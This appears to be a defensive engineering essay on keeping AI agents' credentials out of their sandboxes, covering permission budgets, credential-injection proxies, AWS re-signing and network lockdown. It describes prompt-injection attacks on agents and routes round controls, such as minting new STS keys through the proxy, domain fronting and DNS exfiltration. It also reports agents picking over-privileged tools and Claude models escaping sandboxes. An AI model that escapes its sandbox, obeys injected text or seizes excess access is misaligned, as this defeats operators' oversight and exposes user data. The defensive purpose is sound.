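Cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, according to a survey reported in a March 2023 post by Joy Chik on Microsoft's security blog. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure. The post was about new features in Microsoft's identity products, so the company had a commercial reason to highlight the problem. The figure also predates today's agents, and some unused permissions are needed for emergencies. But even if half of the unused permissions were justified, about half of all permissions would still be unnecessary.

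In a 2022 study, Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that build and test software, could write to their code repository when they should have had only read access. The share is probably this high mostly because people left a default setting unchanged, rather than because thousands of them separately chose write access. The same problem matters for agents, because their permissions often come from defaults too.

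Only the remaining figure concerns agents' own choices. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete with any of several tools, some more powerful than necessary. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios. Some agents started with the powerful tool, while others switched to it after a safer one failed temporarily. Yang and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation, and real work rarely offers such neat alternatives, so the rate in practice could be quite different. They also report that further training made the models much less likely to choose unnecessarily powerful tools.

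The broad permissions in the cloud and GitHub figures matter more if agents turn to a stronger tool when a weaker one fails. Excess permissions often cause no harm when people hold them, because people never use most of them. An agent that behaves this way is more likely to use whatever permissions it has, even when nobody is attacking it.

### A budget for permissions

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission is a lease that expires. Holding it uses up a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline. Some combinations are forbidden regardless of the remaining budget. In particular, a session can't combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change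 things.

The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system adds up the weights and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. For a combination of three elements, the multiplier is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. Repeated requests raise the price further.

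A coding agent that has read bug reports from strangers has already been exposed to untrusted text, which counts as one element. Permission to read a public project's code then uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to the project introduces a second element, and the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent can see these rates before it chooses a tool. In a simulated task, it read the code first, asked for write access only when it was ready to make the fix, and gave both permissions back afterwards, using 93 units in total. Asking for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

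In a simulated attack, a malicious bug report contained instructions for the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gained read access to eight private projects before its remaining budget was too small for another, and the ban on dangerous combinations blocked both attempts to publish. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and don't present the simulation as an empirical result. Even if the results are taken at face value, the ban provided most of the protection. The agent had access to each project for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read the code, and the budget did nothing to stop it from publishing what it had read. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and suggest banning irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

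There is some evidence that showing agents how powerful their tools are affects which ones they choose. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios. Adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format didn't help. But on most models, the agents mainly tried the safer tools first and then used the powerful one. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. The best configuration raised the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the rest, the agent either used a risky tool or didn't finish the task, so a company can't rely on labels and instructions alone, and the cloud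 or a proxy has to refuse access beyond what the task needs.

### Whether narrow credentials make a proxy unnecessary

A proxy may seem unnecessary if the cloud already refuses everything outside a narrow policy. Someone who steals the nightly report's credential can access only some sales files, and only for a few minutes. Red Hat accepts this kind of risk with its gateway, which gives the agent a short-lived AWS credential to call the storage service directly.

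Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues against relying on narrow scoping because it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic's solution is to keep tokens entirely out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

Anthropic's objection is partly right, because a capable model may find uses for its permissions that the person who wrote the policy never considered. The nightly agent can write only one file, but it could fill that file with instructions aimed at another agent that reads the reports. However capable the model becomes, though, AWS will still block it from deleting a file if the credential doesn't permit it. A proxy wouldn't solve the problem of unforeseen uses, because the agent could write the same file through the proxy without seeing the credential. The objection is therefore a reason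 to be cautious about any permission, not specifically a reason to hide the token. Anthropic also gives no example of Claude exploiting a limited token in this way.

Anthropic's other, better argument is that an attacker with stolen tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. The nightly credential wouldn't allow that, but many credentials let their holder launch programs or create more credentials, which can turn a few minutes of stolen access into long-term access. If the credential stays in a proxy, the attacker has to keep controlling the agent and send every request through the proxy, where the company can log it and cut it off.

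Relying on narrow credentials alone also requires that they be available. Google's method covers only storage. Slack doesn't offer sufficiently fine-grained credentials, so Red Hat's gateway filters the agent's requests to Slack, acting as a proxy. Many agent tools still depend on permanent secrets. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Keeping a key away from the agent is much more important when the key is broad and permanent.

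For the nightly report, the narrow credential may well be enough without a proxy if the sales figures aren't very sensitive. If the company uses a proxy, the proxy can assume the role, attach the session policy and hold the 15-minute credential instead of giving it to the agent. Even if the proxy's rules contained a mistake, the agent couldn't read the payroll records, because AWS would refuse the request.

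## How a proxy adds credentials the agent never sees

A proxy can hold the nightly report's 15-minute credential for the agent, but it can't just add the credential to a request, because AWS requires a signature. Most online services are simpler and accept a fixed token in a header, one of the labelled lines before a request's main content, or body.

### From placeholder to real token

Suppose a coding agent has to open a pull request on GitHub. Its tools expect to find a token, and some programs refuse to start without one. The operator therefore gives the sandbox a placeholder token, a stand-in value that GitHub would reject. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, which describes the company's own open-source proxy, uses the placeholder `__github_token__`. The exchange goes like this:

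1. The agent's program puts the placeholder in the header where GitHub expects a token, and sends the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies the agent session that is calling.
3. It looks up the destination, api.github.com, in its rules and finds which credential belongs there.
4. It fetches the real token from a store outside the sandbox.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
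6. It removes any secret from GitHub's response and passes the rest to the agent.

Infisical describes the first five steps. Other systems add the sixth, and they carry out the rest in different ways.

The proxy can't rely on a name the agent supplies to identify the caller, because a prompt injection could tell one agent to use another's name. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running customers' agents, the proxy receives a token associated with the session. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a stricter research prototype. Its proxy checks with the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and each permission works only in the session that requested it. Every call also carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so an attacker can't record a call and send it again. Infisical advises operators to make the proxy reachable only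 from the agent's private network, since strangers could use a public one to make authenticated calls.

The proxy adds the GitHub token only when the destination matches, so if an injected instruction tells the agent to send its token to an attacker's server, the attacker gets only the placeholder. The rules can be narrower than a whole site. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy that adds a GitHub token only when the address begins with certain paths. Docker's *Manage credentials* covers sandboxes that run on a developer's own computer. For third-party add-ons, the user must approve each credential and the domains that may receive it. However, Docker makes a stored service credential available to all of a user's sandboxes unless the user restricts it to one.

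The real token may come from the computer's password store, a password manager or a separate secrets service. Docker also lets the user specify a command that prints the token. This command runs outside the sandbox, so if its script is in a folder the agent can edit, the agent could rewrite the script and Docker would run the agent's code on the developer's computer. Docker tells users to keep such scripts out of any folder the sandbox can write to.

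After fetching a service token this way, Docker caches it for 55 minutes by default. This saves time, but if a company replaces the token at its source, the proxy may keep sending the old one until the 55 minutes are up. Loganathan describes a similar arrangement for short-lived tokens, in which the proxy gets the right headers from the company's own login service and caches them for a set time. If the login service returns an error, the proxy refuses the agent's request.

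One of the two ways to insert the token is to overwrite the whole authentication header, whatever the agent put there, as Docker does for its standard services. This works only if the proxy is set up to put each service's token in the right place, and an operator can get that wrong. When Kenney and colleagues tested their vault with FRED, a service for economic data, the vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. The request failed and the agent couldn't do its work, though no key leaked.

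Infisical avoids this problem by replacing the placeholder wherever it appears in the outgoing request, so the proxy doesn't need to know each service's conventions. If it does this everywhere, including in the request body, an agent could write the placeholder into a public GitHub comment and the proxy would replace it with the real token, making the token public. Checking the destination wouldn't prevent this, because GitHub is an approved destination. Docker substitutes placeholders only in headers, which prevents this leak.

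Responses can also expose secrets. Some services repeat part of a request in an error message or debugging page, and others return new secrets, such as the token issued when a program signs in through OAuth. Docker's proxy normally replaces the token with a stand-in value before the response reaches the sandbox. An add-on can switch this off and receive the real token, which Docker warns reduces the isolation. CapSeal's proxy also removes credentials from responses. But such a filter has to recognise a secret to remove it, and it may miss one that the service has encoded or split. It is safer to avoid sending credentials to services that repeat them.

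### Three ways to keep the token outside

The sequence above assumes that the proxy can read the agent's request. Whether it can depends on the design.

| Design | What the agent holds | What the proxy can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom tool | The tool's name and options | Calls to that tool | Somebody has to write and maintain a tool for each service |
| Network proxy with TLS termination | A placeholder and the proxy's certificate | All the traffic it decrypts | Managing certificates, and catching programs that ignore the proxy |
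| Access attached at setup | A ready-made connection to one resource | At most, traffic to that resource | The operator has to know in advance what the agent will need |

With a custom tool, the agent calls a named function such as "open a pull request", and a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated call. Managed Agents works this way for services other than git. Claude calls MCP tools through a dedicated proxy, which uses the session's token to find the right OAuth credentials in a vault. Anthropic says the harness, the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, never has the credentials either. In an earlier version, Anthropic put the harness, the credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container, so a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment.

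A custom tool can also limit what the agent can do. A tool that only opens pull requests, for example, gives the agent no way to delete a project. In CapSeal, the operator can restrict a web request to one method, one address and a fixed structure for the body. But coding agents also run ordinary programs, such as package installers and cloud command-line tools, which contact services directly instead of going through the custom tool. Infisical therefore prefers a proxy that works with the programs the agent already uses.

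Encryption makes it difficult for a proxy to add credentials. Nearly all web services use TLS, which encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to prove the server's identity. An ordinary proxy passes the encrypted data through a tunnel. It receives the site's hostname, but as Anthropic explains, it can't read or change the request, so it can't insert a token.

The solution is TLS termination, in which the proxy decrypts the connection, changes the request and encrypts it again. When a program in the sandbox tries to reach GitHub, the proxy answers with a certificate for GitHub that it made itself. The program would normally reject this certificate, but it accepts it because the operator has added the proxy to the sandbox's list of trusted certificate issuers. The proxy can then read the request, insert the token and send it to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

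Docker's sandboxes use a proxy of this type, which runs on the developer's computer. It intercepts the sandbox's requests, so the programs inside don't need a special tool. Docker has built-in settings for 11 services, most of them AI providers, along with GitHub. Users can add others.

The proxy can read the private code, customer records and model conversations that pass through it, so the company must trust it with that data as well as with its keys. The proxy can also add credentials only to requests that reach it. Many programs follow a standard setting that tells them to use a proxy, but Anthropic notes that some don't, including the usual way of making web requests in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. The operator can redirect their traffic at the network level instead. Loganathan says LangSmith does this because agents often run code that nobody has checked to see whether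 it follows the setting.

Some programs let the operator replace the service's address with that of a local proxy, which is simpler and avoids certificates. Claude Code, for example, can send its requests for model output to the proxy unencrypted, and the proxy adds the key and encrypts each request before sending it to Anthropic. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) proposes the same arrangement with a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, and the sidecar holds the keys.

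SSH, an encrypted login method that git can also use, has no web headers, so it needs different treatment. By default, Docker connects the sandbox to the developer's SSH agent, a small program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds private keys and signs login challenges. Code in the sandbox can ask for signatures but can't copy a key. Jin and colleagues reject this approach because an AI agent that can request signatures still has a powerful and loosely controlled way to log in. CapSeal's proxy instead checks the server's identity and then runs an approved command there on the agent's behalf, which they admit breaks some existing ways of working. Docker does limit which servers the sandbox can reach, so the disagreement is mainly about what the AI agent may do after logging in. For a server that holds anything valuable, CapSeal's stricter rule seems worth the trouble.

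The last design attaches a credential to a resource before the agent starts, as Managed Agents does for git. While preparing the sandbox, Anthropic copies each code repository using its access token, then connects the token to the repository's remote, the saved address git uses to send and receive changes. Claude can then push and pull without handling the token.

Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is kept after that. A common way to connect a token to a git remote is to write it into a configuration file in the project's folder, where any command in the sandbox could read it. But Anthropic also says that code in the sandbox can never reach the tokens, so the remote presumably leads to a program outside that adds them. Anyone copying the design has to keep the token out of the sandbox too. Otherwise the agent doesn't need to read the token but still can, and an attacker could tell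 it to.

Attached access suits a job that concerns one repository. In the 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub, a token limited to one repository would have protected the user's other projects. But if an agent discovers halfway through a job that it needs a second repository, it can't get access to it without help.

### Why AWS needs a new signature

A GitHub request includes the token, so the proxy can replace a placeholder with the real one. AWS requests normally don't include the secret key. Instead, the program uses the key to calculate a signature over the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. If the agent's program signs with a placeholder key, the request contains a wrong signature and no placeholder for the proxy to replace. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin*, the documentation for an add-on to a credential proxy, gives this as the reason plain substitution fails. The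 proxy has to sign the request again with the real key.

AWS's signing method, Signature Version 4 (SigV4), uses two standard calculations, a hash and an HMAC. A hash turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An HMAC combines a key with a message to produce a code that only someone with the same key can reproduce, and working back from the code to the key is impractical.

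AWS doesn't use the secret key on the request directly. The program first derives a signing key, using the result of each step as the key for the next. In these formulas, the key comes first and the message second:

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2          = HMAC(k1, region)
k3          = HMAC(k2, service)
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
```

The region is the group of data centres that handles the request. Because of this derivation, a signing key works only for one service in one region, and for up to seven days from the date used to derive it. AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* notes that a company can share signing keys with its servers and keep the secret key in one safe place. A company could also give a proxy only a signing key, so that someone who broke into the proxy would find a key for storage in one region rather than the secret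 key.

AWS's documentation includes a worked example with sample keys, a request from May 2013 to read the first ten bytes of a file. The program arranges the request in a fixed format, called the canonical request, so that AWS will arrive at exactly the same text:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` | The operation, a read |
| `/test.txt` | The file |
| (empty) | There are no extra options in the address |
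| `host:examplebucket.s3.amazonaws.com` | The bucket that holds the file |
| `range:bytes=0-9` | Only the first ten bytes |
| `x-amz-content-sha256:e3b0c442…` | The hash of the body, which is empty |
| `x-amz-date:20130524T000000Z` | The date and time |
| (empty) | The end of the headers |
| `host;range;x-amz-content-sha256;x-amz-date` | The headers that the signature covers |
| `e3b0c442…` | The hash of the body again |

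If an agent made this request from a sandbox, the proxy would handle it as follows:

1. The agent's program signs the request with placeholder keys, as it would with real ones.
2. The proxy checks the request against its rules and removes the useless signature.
3. It builds the canonical request and calculates its hash, which begins 7344ae5b.
4. It puts that hash into a short text called the string to sign, along with the name of the method, the time, and the scope `20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request`.
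5. It derives the signing key from the real secret key, using the date, region and service in the scope.
6. It calculates HMAC(signing key, string to sign). With AWS's sample key, the signature begins f0e8bdb8.
7. It puts the signature in the authorisation header, together with the scope, the list of signed headers and the public part of the real key, and forwards the request.

AWS looks up the secret key that belongs to the public part, repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the signatures match. The nightly report uses a temporary credential, so the proxy would also add the session token in a separate header. The storage service requires the signature to cover that header too.

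The proxy must finish any checks or changes to the signed parts of the request before it signs the request. If it changed the file name after step 6, AWS would calculate a different signature and refuse the request.

An AWS signature that leaked back into the sandbox in a response would be of little use, because it covers only one particular request. AWS also says that in most cases it refuses a request that arrives more than five minutes after its timestamp. By contrast, a leaked GitHub token lets whoever finds it make any request the token allows.

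The proxy needs the region and the service to derive the right key. Varlock's proxy reads both from the scope in the placeholder signature, so the agent's program must sign its requests even though the signature is invalid. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* documents another sandbox proxy, which takes the region from the web address and the service from the operator's settings.

Uploads are harder to handle because the proxy must have the whole body before it can sign it and start sending. In this mode, NVIDIA's proxy rejects bodies larger than 10 mebibytes. For big uploads, the proxy can instead sign just the headers and mark the body as unsigned. TLS still protects the body on its way to AWS, but AWS no longer checks it against the signature.

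Some programs also sign a large file in chunks, with a separate signature for each. NVIDIA's proxy can't reproduce these signatures, and Varlock's proxy blocks such requests. Aembit, which sells a similar proxy, describes having to remove the program's signatures and sign the data again as it streams through. Varlock warns that current AWS software by default uses a form of chunked upload that Varlock's proxy can't sign again, so users have to change a setting before uploads work.

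Varlock's proxy also blocks pre-signed links, which carry a signature in the web address so someone without an AWS account can download a file. A program creates these links without contacting AWS, so the proxy has no request to sign. An agent that sends customers download links would need another way to make them, such as a custom tool.

Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, is an exception within AWS because it also accepts an API key as a bearer token, according to Docker's *AWS Bedrock*. A proxy can insert that key like any other, but the company loses the protection of a signature that works for only one request. Many storage services from other companies use AWS's signing method, according to Varlock, so a proxy that can sign requests again is useful beyond AWS.

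### Tests of secrecy and speed

The research on credential injection is recent and sparse, and much of it comes from people who built the systems they tested. Its best-supported claim is that the agent can't copy the credential.

*CapSeal* reports test results, although its abstract mentions only an evaluation plan. Jin and colleagues compared their proxy with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. When a prompt asked for the web API key, both of those systems revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. The paper's confidence intervals for other results imply about 100 trials per scenario. This comparison confirms that the agent had a key to leak when it was given credentials directly and had none when it used the proxy. The 100% leak rate doesn't estimate how often real agents give up their keys, because scripts ran the tests with fixed prompts.

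The remaining results were the same for all three systems. None leaked an SSH key or allowed a request to an unauthorised address or an unauthorised command, and all completed every legitimate task. CapSeal has detailed rules against unauthorised use, but these tests can't show that the rules help, because the systems without them did just as well.

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's commercial vault in the company's own account on 27 September 2026. They wrote down the expected results of 16 checks, then ran the checks from inside the sandbox, and all 16 passed. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code supplied no token. The checks found no credential among the sandbox's 20 environment variables or at 12 common file locations, and the code couldn't reach the metadata services that provide cloud credentials.

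They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, to check whether the vault would attach a credential to the wrong destination, and it didn't. This is good evidence for destination matching but doesn't test response filtering, since the echo services never received a secret to repeat. The study also didn't test what happens if an approved service becomes malicious or redirects a request to another site. A proxy that followed the redirect itself could send the credential to that site. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call the study a functional check, not a certification. The failed FRED request doesn't count against the 16, because they scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure.

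*Caging the Agents* documents the problem of exposed credentials well but gives no measurements of the sidecar. It concerns nine agents in daily use at a healthcare technology company. An audit there found 12 API keys in a single agent's startup file, and any user of the machine could read other agents' credential files. The company fixed the audit's serious findings by deleting exposed keys and correcting file permissions. Maiti says the sidecar eliminates this whole class of problem, and the abstract describes the design as deployed. But a later section calls it the "current migration target", and the newest version the company had installed still kept credentials in a file.

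Only *CapSeal* measures the delay that a credential proxy adds. The proxy added 0.149 milliseconds to a median of 0.160 for web requests, and 0.208 milliseconds to a median of 7.470 for SSH commands. Each figure comes from 500 requests to local servers, with no language model involved. Jin and colleagues also found their proxy faster than two other defences, but they tested it against simplified versions of both that they had rebuilt themselves, so that comparison deserves little weight.

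Maiti mentions a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds when the agent opens a new connection. This delay comes from gVisor, a layer that isolates the agent's container from the rest of the machine, not from the sidecar. Kenney and colleagues did not measure delay. None of the three papers measures how long a proxy takes to decrypt traffic or re-sign an AWS request.

Even so, the proxy's processing time is unlikely to slow most agents much. Maiti puts a single call to the language model at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the delay CapSeal adds. The distance between the agent and the proxy could add more delay. Infisical notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row and recommends putting the proxy close to the agent. If a distant proxy added 50 milliseconds to each of 300 calls, the agent would wait an extra 15 seconds, compared with less than 0.05 seconds at CapSeal's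 rate.

### What the agent can still do

Injection guarantees that code in the sandbox can't copy the stored secret only if the sandbox contains no other copy, the proxy never sends the secret to a service that will return it in readable form, and the proxy is isolated from the agent. Infisical recommends running the two on separate machines, because containers on one machine share a kernel, and a single kernel flaw could expose the proxy's memory. Maiti's sidecar runs beside the agent and relies on gVisor to make such an attack harder. A separate machine is the better choice for a proxy that holds a company's most powerful keys.

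Even with this guarantee, the agent can use the credential. As Maiti says, an attacker who compromises the agent gets access to the proxy instead of the keys, and can make any request that the proxy's rules and the credential's permissions allow until the operator closes the session.

An agent can get around this by requesting new credentials from a service that issues them, which an operator could easily overlook. The proxy will authenticate that request like any other. NVIDIA's documentation includes an example rule that gives a sandbox full access to STS, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. If the real credential has permission to take on a role, the agent can request that role from STS through the proxy, and the response will contain a new, working key. A filter that checks only for the stored secret will miss it. The agent can copy this key out of the sandbox and use it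 without the proxy until it expires. To prevent this, the operator has to either block requests that create credentials or remove the new keys from the responses.

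## Making the proxy the only way out

The proxy's rules and log cover only the requests that pass through it. If the nightly-report agent also has an ordinary internet connection, an attacker can use a prompt injection to tell it to fetch the sales figures through the proxy, as its rules permit, and then send them directly to the attacker's server. The proxy would log only the read. Hiding the AWS credential doesn't prevent this, because sending data to the attacker's server doesn't require it.

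An agent may also bypass the proxy when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and warns that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. A safe deployment therefore has to block every route except the proxy.

### Settings that programs can ignore

The standard way to point programs at a proxy is to put its address in two environment variables, HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, but some programs ignore them. According to Anthropic, git and the package installers pip and npm follow them, and Node.js can do so from version 24 with an extra setting. The variables don't stop a program from connecting directly, and an agent that writes its own code can accidentally produce one that does.

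A better approach is to redirect connections at the network level to a transparent proxy, for example with iptables, a firewall built into Linux. But an agent that gains administrator rights in its sandbox can delete any rules stored there. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, has six main isolation mechanisms, and that only two would still work if the agent took full control of its virtual machine. Those two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, and the network restriction should also be enforced there.

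The operator also has to decide who can make exceptions to the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run without it. Nothing in the first version of Cowork could grant an exception. That design suits the nightly report, which runs unattended.

### Networks with no other route

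Docker can start a container with the option `--network none`, which leaves it without a network connection, so direct connections and name lookups fail. The operator runs the proxy on the host, the machine that runs the container, and gives the container access to the proxy's Unix socket. This is a special file through which programs on one machine exchange data. Most programs expect a network address, so a small relay inside the container passes their requests to the socket. An agent that tampered with the relay would only lose its own connection to the proxy.

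A virtual machine can work in much the same way. Anthropic describes one that has no external network interface and communicates with a proxy on the host through vsock, a direct channel between the two. It also has its own kernel, which avoids the shared-kernel risk of containers. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 mebibytes of extra memory, so a company could easily use a fresh machine for each report.

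Both designs put the proxy on the same physical machine as the agent. To keep them on separate machines, a company can use the cloud's own network controls:

1. It puts the sandbox in a private subnet, a section of its cloud network with no gateway to the internet.
2. It sets the firewall to refuse all outgoing traffic from the sandbox except connections to the proxy's address and port.
3. It puts the proxy in a different subnet, which has a route to the services the agent needs.

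The second step is easy to miss because the large providers allow outgoing traffic by default. According to AWS, the default outbound rule in a security group, which is a firewall around a machine, allows all traffic. Microsoft says Azure's default rule allowing internet traffic can't be removed, only overridden by a higher-priority rule. Google Cloud's *Automatically created firewall rules* describes an implied rule that also allows outgoing connections. According to Google Cloud, each of its firewall rules covers either IPv4 or IPv6 addresses, so a network that uses both needs two deny rules. On Google Cloud and Azure, new rules don't close existing connections, so the operator should restart the sandbox after tightening the rules.

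Even a subnet without an internet gateway may have another exit. VPC endpoints connect a private network (a virtual private cloud, or VPC) to AWS services without crossing the internet. AWS warns that an endpoint's default policy grants full access. If an attacker supplied a credential for a bucket outside the company, a sandbox that could reach the storage endpoint might therefore send files there. Only the proxy should be able to reach the endpoint. Open Exam Prep's study guide *1.3 VPC Security* explains that one type, the gateway endpoint, attaches to a subnet's routing table. The company can attach it to the routing table for the proxy's subnet and leave it off the sandbox's.

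### Services that the cloud firewall doesn't block

Cloud firewalls also exempt some of the provider's own services, including the metadata service, which hands out a machine's role credentials, and DNS, which turns site names into network addresses.

| Provider | Closing the metadata service | Closing name lookups |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security groups can't block it. Turn it off in the machine's settings. | Security groups can't block Amazon's DNS. Use Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. |
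| Google Cloud | Firewall rules can't block it. Run the sandbox in a container or virtual machine with no network of its own. | The metadata server also answers lookups, so the same isolation is necessary. |
| Azure | Add a rule denying the service tag `AzurePlatformIMDS`. | Add a rule denying the service tag `AzurePlatformDNS`. |

On AWS, setting `HttpEndpoint` to `disabled` turns the service off. AWS's *LaunchTemplateInstanceMetadataOptions* lists the default as enabled. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a value chosen when someone launches a machine overrides the account's default. An administrator can also change the setting while the machine is running unless a policy forbids it, so the company should add one. Turning the service off breaks any software that depends on it, which is another reason to give the sandbox its own machine.

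If other software on the host needs the metadata service, the operator can block only the sandbox. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* gives iptables rules that let only one trusted user reach the service, but by default these rules disappear when the machine restarts. For Amazon's container service, ECS, AWS says the operator can block containers in awsvpc network mode by setting `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS=true`. This setting doesn't block containers that share the host's network.

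A weaker option is the hop limit, which caps how many network steps the service's session token can travel. AWS says a limit of 1 keeps the token on the machine, which usually puts it out of reach of a container with its own network. But AWS sets the limit to 2 when an account requires the newer version of the service by default. The hop limit also does nothing if the older version is still on, because that version gives out credentials without a token.

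Any of these settings can be wrong, so the sandbox's machine should have a role with almost no permissions, or no role at all. It shouldn't be able to take on the reporting role, which only the proxy needs. Then, if the metadata service is left open by mistake, the agent can get at most a credential that can do very little.

### Refusing a credential used anywhere else

A credential might still leak from the proxy's side, for example through a badly protected log. AWS can refuse to accept it from anywhere except the proxy's network. An administrator adds this statement to the reporting role's policy, using the ID of the proxy's storage endpoint:

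```json
{ "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-1a2b3c4d" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  } }
```

The names beginning with "aws:" are condition keys, which are facts about a request that AWS supplies and a policy can test. `aws:SourceVpce` is the ID of the endpoint that the request came through. AWS denies the request if this ID doesn't match the one in the policy, or is missing because the request came over the internet. The other condition exempts requests that an AWS service makes on the role's behalf. For example, when the proxy reads an encrypted file, the storage service may have to call AWS's key-management service, and that call no longer carries the endpoint's ID.

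AWS documents several keys of this kind, and choosing the wrong one can leave a gap or block the proxy itself:

| Condition key | What it identifies | Use here |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:SourceVpce` | One VPC endpoint | The best fit, provided only the proxy can reach the endpoint |
| `aws:SourceVpc` | A whole private network | Weaker, because other machines in the network may also qualify |
| `aws:VpcSourceIp` | The caller's private address, for requests through an endpoint | An extra check that the caller is the proxy's machine |
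| `aws:SourceIp` | The caller's public address | Only for a proxy that reaches AWS over the internet, since the key is absent when a request uses an endpoint |
| `aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc` and `aws:Ec2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4` | The network and private address of the machine that received the credential | Protecting the role of the proxy's own machine |

The last pair of keys lets a policy compare where AWS delivered a credential with where a request comes from. The policy needs both keys because different private networks can use the same addresses. AWS explains that these keys work only with credentials issued to a machine, so they don't cover the nightly credential, which the proxy gets by assuming a role.

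As AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* points out, naming individual endpoints works well for a few accounts or a specific workload but becomes harder as a company adds networks. In August 2025 AWS (2025) announced condition keys that identify the account or organisation that owns the endpoint. `aws:VpceAccount`, for example, accepts any endpoint in a given account. These keys save work for a large company but are too broad to tie one credential to one proxy.

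The denial also limits the damage if an agent requests a new key for the reporting role through the proxy, because an attacker who received a copy couldn't use it from elsewhere. The denial protects only AWS credentials, so a stolen GitHub token would still work unless GitHub imposed a similar limit.

### Why the hostname is a weak check

Closing the network brings every request to the proxy, but without TLS termination the proxy still can't read the encrypted ones. It has access only to the hostname the program requested, the port, and the timing and amount of traffic.

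The proxy gets the hostname from the program in the sandbox, so it may be false. Many sites share a hosting network, so a program can name an approved site when it opens the tunnel and then send an encrypted request for a different site on the same network. This is called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that its open-source sandbox runtime, which checks only the hostname by default, may not stop it. If the proxy terminates TLS, it can compare the hostname inside the request with the one it approved and refuse the request if they differ.

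A hostname check is still more practical than a list of network addresses, because cloud services often change their addresses. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* recommends filtering by hostname in that case. Hostname filtering makes sense as a second barrier around the proxy's own subnet. But for the nightly report, the proxy has to read each request to sign it, so it doesn't need to tunnel traffic to any site unread.

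### Name lookups, databases and SSH

Blocking web traffic isn't enough to make the proxy the only way out, because a DNS lookup can carry data out even if no connection follows. The resolver that answers the lookup may forward it to a server run by the domain's owner, and the name being looked up can contain data.

It is safest if the sandbox makes no DNS lookups. A program that uses the proxy settings gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy finds the address. With a transparent proxy, programs usually look up an address before they connect, so the operator has to permit some lookups and limit them to approved names. AWS's *Security group rules* recommends DNS Firewall for this. DNS Firewall rules apply to a whole VPC, so if the proxy is in the same VPC as the sandbox, the list must also include the names the proxy needs.

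Databases and SSH use their own protocols, which a web proxy can't check, so the firewall rule that closes the sandbox should cover every protocol and port, not just those for web traffic. The proxy should also limit tunnels to approved hosts and ports, since a tunnel can carry these protocols too.

If an agent needs to use a database, a custom tool outside the sandbox can run approved queries for it. But that tool is also outside the closed network and may have its own internet connection. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of its virtual machine, partly because some had to work with databases on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow, as they would with other software. Each server needs its own limits on where it can connect.

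*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform where agents reach internal services through an overlay, a private network built on top of the ordinary one. Each agent gets a certificate when it starts, which services use to identify it. The overlay blocks connections to any service that the agent's policy doesn't permit. Secrets stay in separate containers for the tools that need them. The paper comes from the platform's makers and reports no attack tests. It also doesn't explain how the platform blocks ordinary internet traffic outside the overlay, so a company that adopts it should test that separately.

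### An acceptance test for the nightly report

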